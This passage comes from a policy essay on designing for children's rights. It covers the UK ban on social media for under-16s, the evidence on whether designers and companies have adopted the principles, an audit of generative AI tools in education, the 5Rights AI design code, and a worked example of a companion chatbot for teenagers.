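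Lansdown adds that the Committee applies the best interests principle to children as a group as well as individually. This suits a platform, which decides for all its users at once, but it makes children's interests harder to weigh, because the same rule covers a 14-year-old who is being bullied and one whose only friends are online.

Critics can fairly object that the best interests standard is too vague to settle anything, since it doesn't specify how to weigh safety against expression. UNICEF's *Children's best interests in a digital world* acknowledges that there is little guidance on putting the standard into practice. Another UNICEF article, *How can the digital world uphold children's best interests?*, reports little evidence that children have had a say in defining their best interests online. Livingstone, Cantwell and colleagues themselves found people using the phrase "best interests"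 to replace the full range of children's rights, to justify treating all children alike, and to let one right override the others.

The objection is about half right. The standard rules out some decisions, such as putting profit ahead of children's rights, and it requires a company or government to give reasons that others can challenge. But two careful assessors could follow the whole procedure and reach opposite answers. In the dispute over banning children from social media, people on both sides appeal to children's welfare.

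### The ban on under-16s

The UK government announced on 15 June 2026 that it would bar social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. Its July response confirmed the decision and added the defaults for older teenagers. Ministers laid regulations before Parliament on 8 December, to take effect on 26 May 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026). Services will have to use highly effective age checks. The government expects the rules to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest, but not messaging, music streaming, health or educational services.

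Ministers argue that the companies have had many chances to make their platforms safer and have not gone far or fast enough. They also want to change what families regard as normal, as happened with children and alcohol. Hillman, in *What We Get Wrong About Children and Social Media*, argues that society keeps children from driving and drinking without denying their rights, and that protection should come first where power is so unequal that consent means little. England's Children's Commissioner welcomed the ban as a response to what children had told her, but said its effectiveness would depend on enforcement.

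Parents support the ban far more than children do. The research company Savanta compared answers to the government's open consultation with those from a separate panel survey.

| Support for a minimum age of 16 | Open consultation | Panel survey |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 91% | 76% |
| Children and young people | 19% | 29% (ages 10 to 21) |

The panel figures are a better guide to public opinion than the open consultation, which anyone with strong feelings could answer. In both surveys, about half of the young people preferred to let under-16s use some platforms. The treaty requires the government to take children's views seriously but not to follow them, so it could lawfully disagree if it gave them a good reason.

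Livingstone opposes rushing into a social media ban. In January, after the House of Lords voted for one, her article *The UK shouldn't rush to a social media ban* (2026) called for caution, more evidence and a voice for the children affected. In June, four days before the government's announcement, she said that bans would restrict opportunities that children value "to communicate, learn and relax", and that regulators and companies should make services respect all of children's rights. LSE's *Social media bans risk excluding children from important opportunities* (2026) published her statement with results from a survey of 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 European countries. In the survey, 45% said age limits would not make them feel safer, and 47% said a ban would take away their own responsibility to decide. LSE also reports that "a majority" thought a ban would limit their freedom and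 rights, but its figures (19% somewhat agreeing and 26% strongly) add up to 45%. The survey measured what children expect from a ban, not its actual effects.

Other opponents stress specific things children would lose. Index on Censorship's *Governments should be protecting free expression not banning social media* (2026) points to dyslexic children and children from homes without books who learn from YouTube, and to young people in Nepal who organised protests on Discord. Both services are on the government's list. Dittmer and colleagues report that France's top court blocked a similar French law in August over privacy and freedom of expression. They also argue that children who evade a ban remain exposed to everything it was meant to prevent. Evidence from Australia, which introduced the first such ban, gives this argument some support, because many children there who already had accounts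 have kept them.

Jeffrey Demarco of Save the Children takes a middle position. In *Beyond a ban*, Demarco (2026) accepts that a proportionate ban might reduce some exposure, but he thinks the debate has merged several questions about risk and rights into one.

The two sides disagree less about harm than about whether a regulator can make companies redesign their products. If it can, a ban gives up more than necessary, and the government's settings for 16-year-olds could have applied to 14-year-olds as well, perhaps without the option to turn them off. If it cannot, the ban has the same problem, because it relies on the same companies to run the age checks and the same regulator to supervise them.

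The ban may also encourage better design. It applies to services that show users other people's content and have either an endless feed or certain persuasive features, such as visible likes combined with prominent ways to interact. A company could apparently keep its younger users by removing those features. That would be a much stronger incentive than anything in Child Rights by Design, although a company might find it cheaper to exclude children.

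### What designers and companies have done

Nearly all the evidence of use shows that people have adopted the principles, rather than that products have changed or that children are better off.

The most direct test was of a sister tool, the Playful by Design cards. The researchers developed them with 33 designers and tried them with 30, from companies that made children's media, social platforms, educational games, safety technology and parenting apps. Designers said the cards helped them revisit their priorities, hold difficult discussions and introduce new colleagues to a project. The final report prints their praise beside that of the LEGO Group, which had contributed to the tool. One designer only predicted that such cards "would be really helpful".

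*Applying children's rights to digital products* (Pothong and Livingstone, 2024), a study of competing priorities, seems to draw on the same workshops, so it should not count as a second trial. It used the cards to prompt discussion among 30 designers about their work. Some designers believed that protecting children from risk was enough to satisfy their rights, and overlooked what children should be able to do and take part in. Given the commercial demands on them, they needed a compelling reason to do more as well as a practical method. The cards supply only the method, so the reason has to come from an employer, a customer or a regulator.

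Pothong and Livingstone's 2025 study draws on interviews with 43 people in 15 countries, 36 of them developers and the rest academics or child rights experts. Most of the developers knew little about children's rights or the resources that could guide them, and costs and competing priorities limited what even willing developers could do. These findings are discouraging two years after the guidance came out, but they do not quite measure its uptake. Nineteen of the interviews, all in Europe and North America, were done for the research that produced the guidance, so those interviewees could not have used it. The other 24 interviewees worked mostly in poorer countries that a UK publication was less likely to reach.

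The same study searched the proceedings of two leading design conferences from 2022 to 2024 and counted only 44 of 2,692 papers as relevant to designing for children and their rights. It excluded papers that dealt only with design methods or with privacy and safety, so the low number partly reflects strict criteria.

ySKILLS arranged its findings under the eleven headings, showing that the list can organise a large body of research. The exercise also revealed that the project had little evidence on responsible governance and innovation. It did not test any product against the principles.

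Evidence that products have changed comes mainly from regulation. According to the June statement, many social media companies have made welcome but inadequate safety changes. By then Ofcom had opened over 100 investigations under the Online Safety Act and issued fines totalling just over £4 million, a trivial sum for the largest platforms. Pothong and Livingstone found that developers in Europe were better equipped to respect children's rights than those elsewhere, which is consistent with regulation working. But they recruited participants through their own networks and LinkedIn, and European developers also tend to have more money and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law.

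Evidence of measured benefit to children is the scarcest of all. The closest example is a government pilot in which about 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17 spent four weeks under one of four conditions: a limit of 15 minutes a day per social media app, no social media apps, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or no restriction. Those with restrictions generally reported better sleep and concentration, but some felt isolated. The curfew interfered least with their social lives. These results are teenagers' and parents' own impressions over a short period. The families also imposed the limits themselves, while most of the teenagers' friends kept using social media as usual.

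The Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, will fund independent studies of the ban's effect on mental health, which should provide better evidence. The studies will involve tens of thousands of teenagers across the UK. Nobody has announced a comparable study of products that follow the eleven principles.

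## Applying the principles to AI-driven services

The UN Committee's General Comment No 25 includes artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated systems in the digital environment, so the eleven principles have covered AI from the start. But Livingstone and Pothong published them in March 2023, four months after OpenAI announced ChatGPT, and the AI they wrote about mostly sorted people, recommended things and made predictions. Their guidance does not separately address generative AI, which produces new text or images, or systems that hold conversations.

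### AI in the 2023 guidance

Several chapters touch on AI. Under equity and diversity, the Digital Futures Commission warns of indirect discrimination, in which an AI system excludes a group of children because it relies on assumptions about them. Even well-meaning companies can discriminate in this way. A large media organisation told the researchers that it had looked for bias in its machine-learning systems, found some, and built its own system to counter it.

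Livingstone and Pothong suggest that designers "consider" giving children and parents an easy way to object to automated decisions, and consider turning profiling off by default. The law they cite in their notes is stricter. The UK GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the Age Appropriate Design Code requires profiling to be off by default. A team that skipped the notes could think both measures are optional.

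The chapter on responsibility extends equality law to the way companies select and label training data. Its example of harm is a recruitment process that unintentionally filters someone out. For instance, if the people labelling old applications had marked down candidates with a speech impairment, a system trained on those labels would probably do the same.

Under the participation principle, the concern is that recommendation systems may choose information for a child in restrictive, distorting or even destructive ways. Personalisation can also widen what a child sees. Someone at a dating app start-up praised Spotify's discovery feed for showing them things they would not otherwise have found. A designer therefore has to check what a particular system shows and leaves out.

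Livingstone and Pothong are more hopeful in the wellbeing chapter. They write that automated systems can improve decisions about children's social care, provided that teams deal with biased data and with both false positives and false negatives. A false positive could lead to an investigation of a family that has done nothing wrong, while a false negative could leave a child in danger. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, and the guidance doesn't cover how to choose between them.

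All of this advice concerns systems that classify children or select things for them. It still applies to many products, but chatbots also raise other problems.

### The policy response and the audit of EdTech

Livingstone was commenting on AI policy before the guidance came out. In November 2022, Livingstone, Pothong and Atabey replied to a UK government proposal to regulate AI through principles shared across all sectors. In the first of seven points in *Our consultation response to DCMS's policy paper* (2022), they called children's rights "a missing link". The commission published the response, but the three said they were writing in their LSE capacity.

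Livingstone's most detailed work on generative AI is an audit of five products that children use in or for education. For *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) walked through each product, analysed its policies, and consulted children, teachers and experts. They organised their analysis by articles of the UNCRC and paragraphs of General Comment No 25, so the audit does not formally test the eleven principles, though it covers many of the same issues.

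| Product | Possible benefits | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (conversations with AI characters) | Creativity and motivation, especially outside school | Weak safeguards, misleading or harmful content, emotional dependency |
| Grammarly (writing assistant) | Help for language learners and children with additional needs | Handling of children's data that contradicts its own commitments, inaccurate AI detection |
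| MagicSchool AI (tools for teachers and pupils) | Less work for teachers, support for learning | Commercial tracking by default, unsafe or misleading chatbot replies |
| Microsoft Copilot (assistant within Microsoft 365) | Accessibility, expression, less work for teachers | Advertising trackers, hidden filters, no clear way to opt out |
| Mind's Eye (art tool for people with disabilities) | Creative expression for children whom other tools exclude | Biased suggestions, unclear data sharing |

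MagicSchool AI exposed children by default to trackers, including some from advertisers on adult sites. Copilot activated advertising trackers when a child user opened it. Across all five products, companies had largely left children out of design and evaluation, and Atabey and colleagues found limited evidence for the products' claimed benefits.

Most of these failures are not new. A designer who followed the 2023 chapters on privacy, consultation and agency would have avoided the trackers, the broken data commitments and the missing opt-out without knowing anything about language models. The audit is therefore good evidence that the older principles still matter and that companies had not put them into practice. The emotional dependency and the unsafe replies are more specific to generative AI.

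Five products are too few to represent the market, and inspecting a product cannot show whether it helps or hinders pupils' learning. The audit dates from August 2025, and companies update such tools often. 5Rights funded the research. Still, the claims about trackers are specific enough for a company or regulator to check.

A child in distress may never mention suicide. Yet in a further test, according to 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights and the LSE’s Digital Futures for Children centre drive transformation*, one system did not engage with children seeking help until they had explicitly mentioned it several times.

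Children often can't avoid these tools. MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design* points out that schools, teachers or platforms usually make the decision to adopt them, and Copilot arrives inside software that many schools already have. The buyer's decisions therefore matter as much as the designer's. The Scottish Government used the audit as one of only four pieces of evidence for its impact assessment on AI in schools, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures*. An LSE press release presented the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill as Parliament's chance to protect pupils.

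*Children's rights in the age of generative AI* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Atabey, September 2025) reports that children in the global South (in Brazil, Kenya, India and Thailand) described both risks and opportunities. LSE quoted Livingstone at the time as saying that children around the world were increasingly using generative AI apps, and that governments and the influential AI companies based in the United States should listen to them. She also wanted children to be heard in the later debate over the social media ban.

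### The 5Rights code for AI

5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) is a separate framework from the eleven principles, but Livingstone is among its listed contributors, and its notes cite Child Rights by Design when explaining children's rights and the phrase "by design and default". Its nine criteria require an AI system to be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable, to provide redress, and to uphold children's rights.

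The 5Rights criterion of reliability has no direct counterpart among the eleven principles. It means that a system keeps working as expected over time and when it receives unusual data, and that people can take control if necessary. The code has no separate criterion for play or learning. 5Rights welcomes beneficial uses of AI but says they are not the subject of the code, which aims to identify and reduce harm. A team that used only the code could build a harmless AI tutor that taught children very little, so the 2023 guidance remains useful alongside it.

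The 5Rights code covers nine stages of an AI system's life, from assembling a team to retiring the system. It corrects two weaknesses of the earlier guidance, at least on paper. It requires monitoring after launch and a plan for shutting the system down, whereas the Double Diamond ends at delivery. It also makes senior executives responsible for significant decisions and requires their written approval at several stages, which addresses Kidron's complaint in her 2023 foreword that business priorities held designers back.

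One of its illustrations shows why the early stages matter. An education department wants to automate the school register, supposedly to save teachers time. Each pupil would carry a fob that tracks their location. But the department also plans to use the data to predict which pupils will misbehave, forecast academic results and inform referrals to social services. Before assessing the project, the team would have to write down all these purposes and ask whether attendance data can support such predictions. It might then drop some of the purposes.

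The code does not exempt small companies. A start-up must prevent its image generator from producing child sexual abuse material as thoroughly as a large company would, while a large company's parcel-delivery chatbot may need no additional safeguards. Anyone who cannot meet the code must either limit the system so that it does not affect children or not build it.

The code's terms are strict, but it is voluntary. 5Rights Foundation's *Reclaiming AI for the next generation* (2025) called on businesses to adopt the code and on regulators to make its provisions enforceable. The code's case studies are illustrations, so they show how a company might use it but not whether children benefit.

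UNICEF's guidance on AI and children addresses governments as well as businesses, and an earlier version of it influenced the code. It overlaps with the eleven principles on safety, privacy, fairness and development, but gives more weight to preparing children for a world where AI is common. Livingstone and Pothong cover this only briefly, when they ask innovators to help teach children how the digital environment works.

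### A companion chatbot, principle by principle

Suppose a company plans a companion chatbot, designed for continuing personal conversation, for users aged 13 and over. Users choose a character, which remembers earlier conversations and messages them if they have been away for a day. Basic use is free, and subscribers get a longer memory. The analysis below applies six of the principles to this invented product and is not Livingstone and Pothong's own advice.

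**Best interests.** The team can start with the existing question of whether it can show how it weighed children's rights against other pressures. The answer may be uncomfortable for this product, because the company earns more if users keep talking, while a lonely 14-year-old might be better off if the conversations helped them make friends and then became less frequent. The team would have to decide whether to count a user who needs the chatbot less as a success. Asking children is necessary but may not settle the matter, because those most attached to the character may be the most eager to keep it as it is.

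**Age appropriate.** The guidance already calls for teams to identify which age groups are likely to use a product, whatever the company intends. Whether a chatbot suits a particular age is harder to judge, because a reviewer can't read every conversation it might have in the way they can watch a whole film before rating it. The team also has to find out whether children understand that they aren't talking to a person. An "AI" label may inform a 16-year-old without changing how a younger child feels about a character that remembers their birthday. The team shouldn't assume that the youngest users face the most danger. 5Rights points out that teenagers use more services with less supervision, so a 15-year-old may be at far greater risk in many situations than a five-year-old.

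**Privacy.** Collecting only necessary data is still the right rule, but the company could argue that a companion needs to remember almost everything. Children may also tell a simulated friend things they wouldn't type into a form. Under the 2023 guidance, companies should use data only in ways a child would reasonably expect, and a child might well expect a friend to keep a secret. The company could let users see and delete each memory, keep conversations out of advertising, and delete memories by default. It should treat its guesses about users the same way, since a label such as "sad girl" is personal data even if it is wrong.

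**Safety.** The four Cs still apply, but less neatly. Sexual messages from a chatbot are harmful content, but they also resemble a contact risk, even though no adult is targeting the child. Because no designer wrote the messages, the team can restrict topics and filter replies but cannot approve every sentence in advance, as it could with a scripted game. It would have to test long conversations as well as single questions, because a character might respond sensibly to one sad message and badly to the twentieth. Researchers can pose as children or use simulated child users to avoid exposing real children to harm. The tests should include indirect requests for help, since one system offered help only after the word "suicide" appeared.

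Safety also conflicts with privacy here, because the company has to analyse intimate conversations to notice a child in crisis. Detecting a crisis automatically and offering the child a helpline would be less intrusive than sending a transcript to parents, who may be part of the problem, but it would sometimes fail a child who needs an adult to step in.

**Development.** A companion could help a child invent stories, practise a language or rehearse a difficult conversation, so the guidance's questions about curiosity and learning at one's own pace apply directly. A new question is what children learn about friendship from a partner that is always available and has no needs of its own. 5Rights warns that relationships with chatbots may affect children's ability to connect with friends and family, and that interrupting how they learn to connect may have lasting effects. These effects are uncertain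 because nobody has yet followed a generation of chatbot users into adulthood. The team could at least watch for children who give up other activities, and avoid characters that discourage them from seeing friends.

**Agency.** Livingstone and Pothong warned against features that cultivate dependency, so emotional dependence is partly an old problem in a stronger form. Their test is whether a child can stop easily and without feeling that they are losing out. The daily message would probably fail it, especially if the character wrote that it missed the child. A paid memory is worse, because the company would be charging a child to stop a friend from forgetting them. Both features would be simple to remove, but some users will become attached to a character without this pressure, and then even a well-intentioned change can hurt them. A child may feel a loss if the company replaces the model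 or closes the service. The guidance offers little help here, though the 5Rights requirement to plan for a system's retirement is useful. The team could give notice, let users save their conversations and direct them to support.

The principles make it fairly easy to identify the product's worst commercial features. They are less useful for judging a companion that is honest, private and free of pressure but that a child prefers to other people. Whether this preference is harmful probably depends on the child, and the company may know very little about the child's life outside the app.

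In *Children online*, the industry body techUK wants regulation to distinguish AI companions from AI tools. This makes sense, as a spelling assistant doesn't need rules about simulated friendship. But the distinction can't depend on the label a company chooses. According to the audit, Character.AI was marketed as educational as well as supportive. A child can also confide in a homework assistant. A test based on how a system behaves and how children use it would be harder to avoid.

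### When another company built the model

The maker of the companion would probably pay for access to a general-purpose language model that another company, perhaps on another continent, had built, rather than train its own. The designers might then object that the eleven principles make them responsible for behaviour they did not create and cannot fully inspect.

They have a point about the replies, because they cannot see all the training data and an update to the model could change the character's behaviour overnight. The 2023 guidance covers products "across the value chain" but doesn't explain how the companies along it should divide responsibility.

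If a model does not meet the 5Rights code, 5Rights considers a product built on it unlikely to meet the code either, so a developer should choose a supplier partly on the assurances it can give. The developer should also document its checks and have a plan for emergencies. The supplier should state in its contracts any limits on use and its continuing responsibilities, and it should reduce harm from products that others build on its system. In one of the code's examples, a company operates a general-purpose model. Its review team has engineers and a privacy lawyer but nobody with expertise in child development, and no senior executive is in charge. 5Rights would have the company fix both problems before assessing the model.

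This division of labour is reasonable, but it assumes that the parties can bargain. A three-person start-up is unlikely to get special terms from one of the largest AI companies. It can test the model itself, switch suppliers or restrict the product to a narrower task. If none of these works, under the code it should not launch the product for children. This is coherent, but the supplier can still sell the same model to a less careful company.

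But the objection is narrower than it first seems, because the companion's makers chose its character, memory, prices and daily message, no matter who supplied the model. They also decide which trackers to install and how a child can complain. Several of the worst findings in the EdTech audit concerned choices like these.

For the rest, the law has to cover the companies that make the models. In the UK, the Age Appropriate Design Code governs how a chatbot likely to be used by children handles their data, but not everything it tells them. The ban on social media for under-16s covers services that show users other people's content, so a chatbot that only produces its own replies appears to fall outside it. 5Rights Foundation's *Inquiry finds UK Government must regulate GenAI and close online safety loopholes* urged the government to regulate generative AI, close gaps in the Online Safety Act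 and adopt the charity's code. A legal duty on model makers would require the start-up's supplier to consider children before anyone builds a product for them, which the start-up could not secure through its own bargaining.
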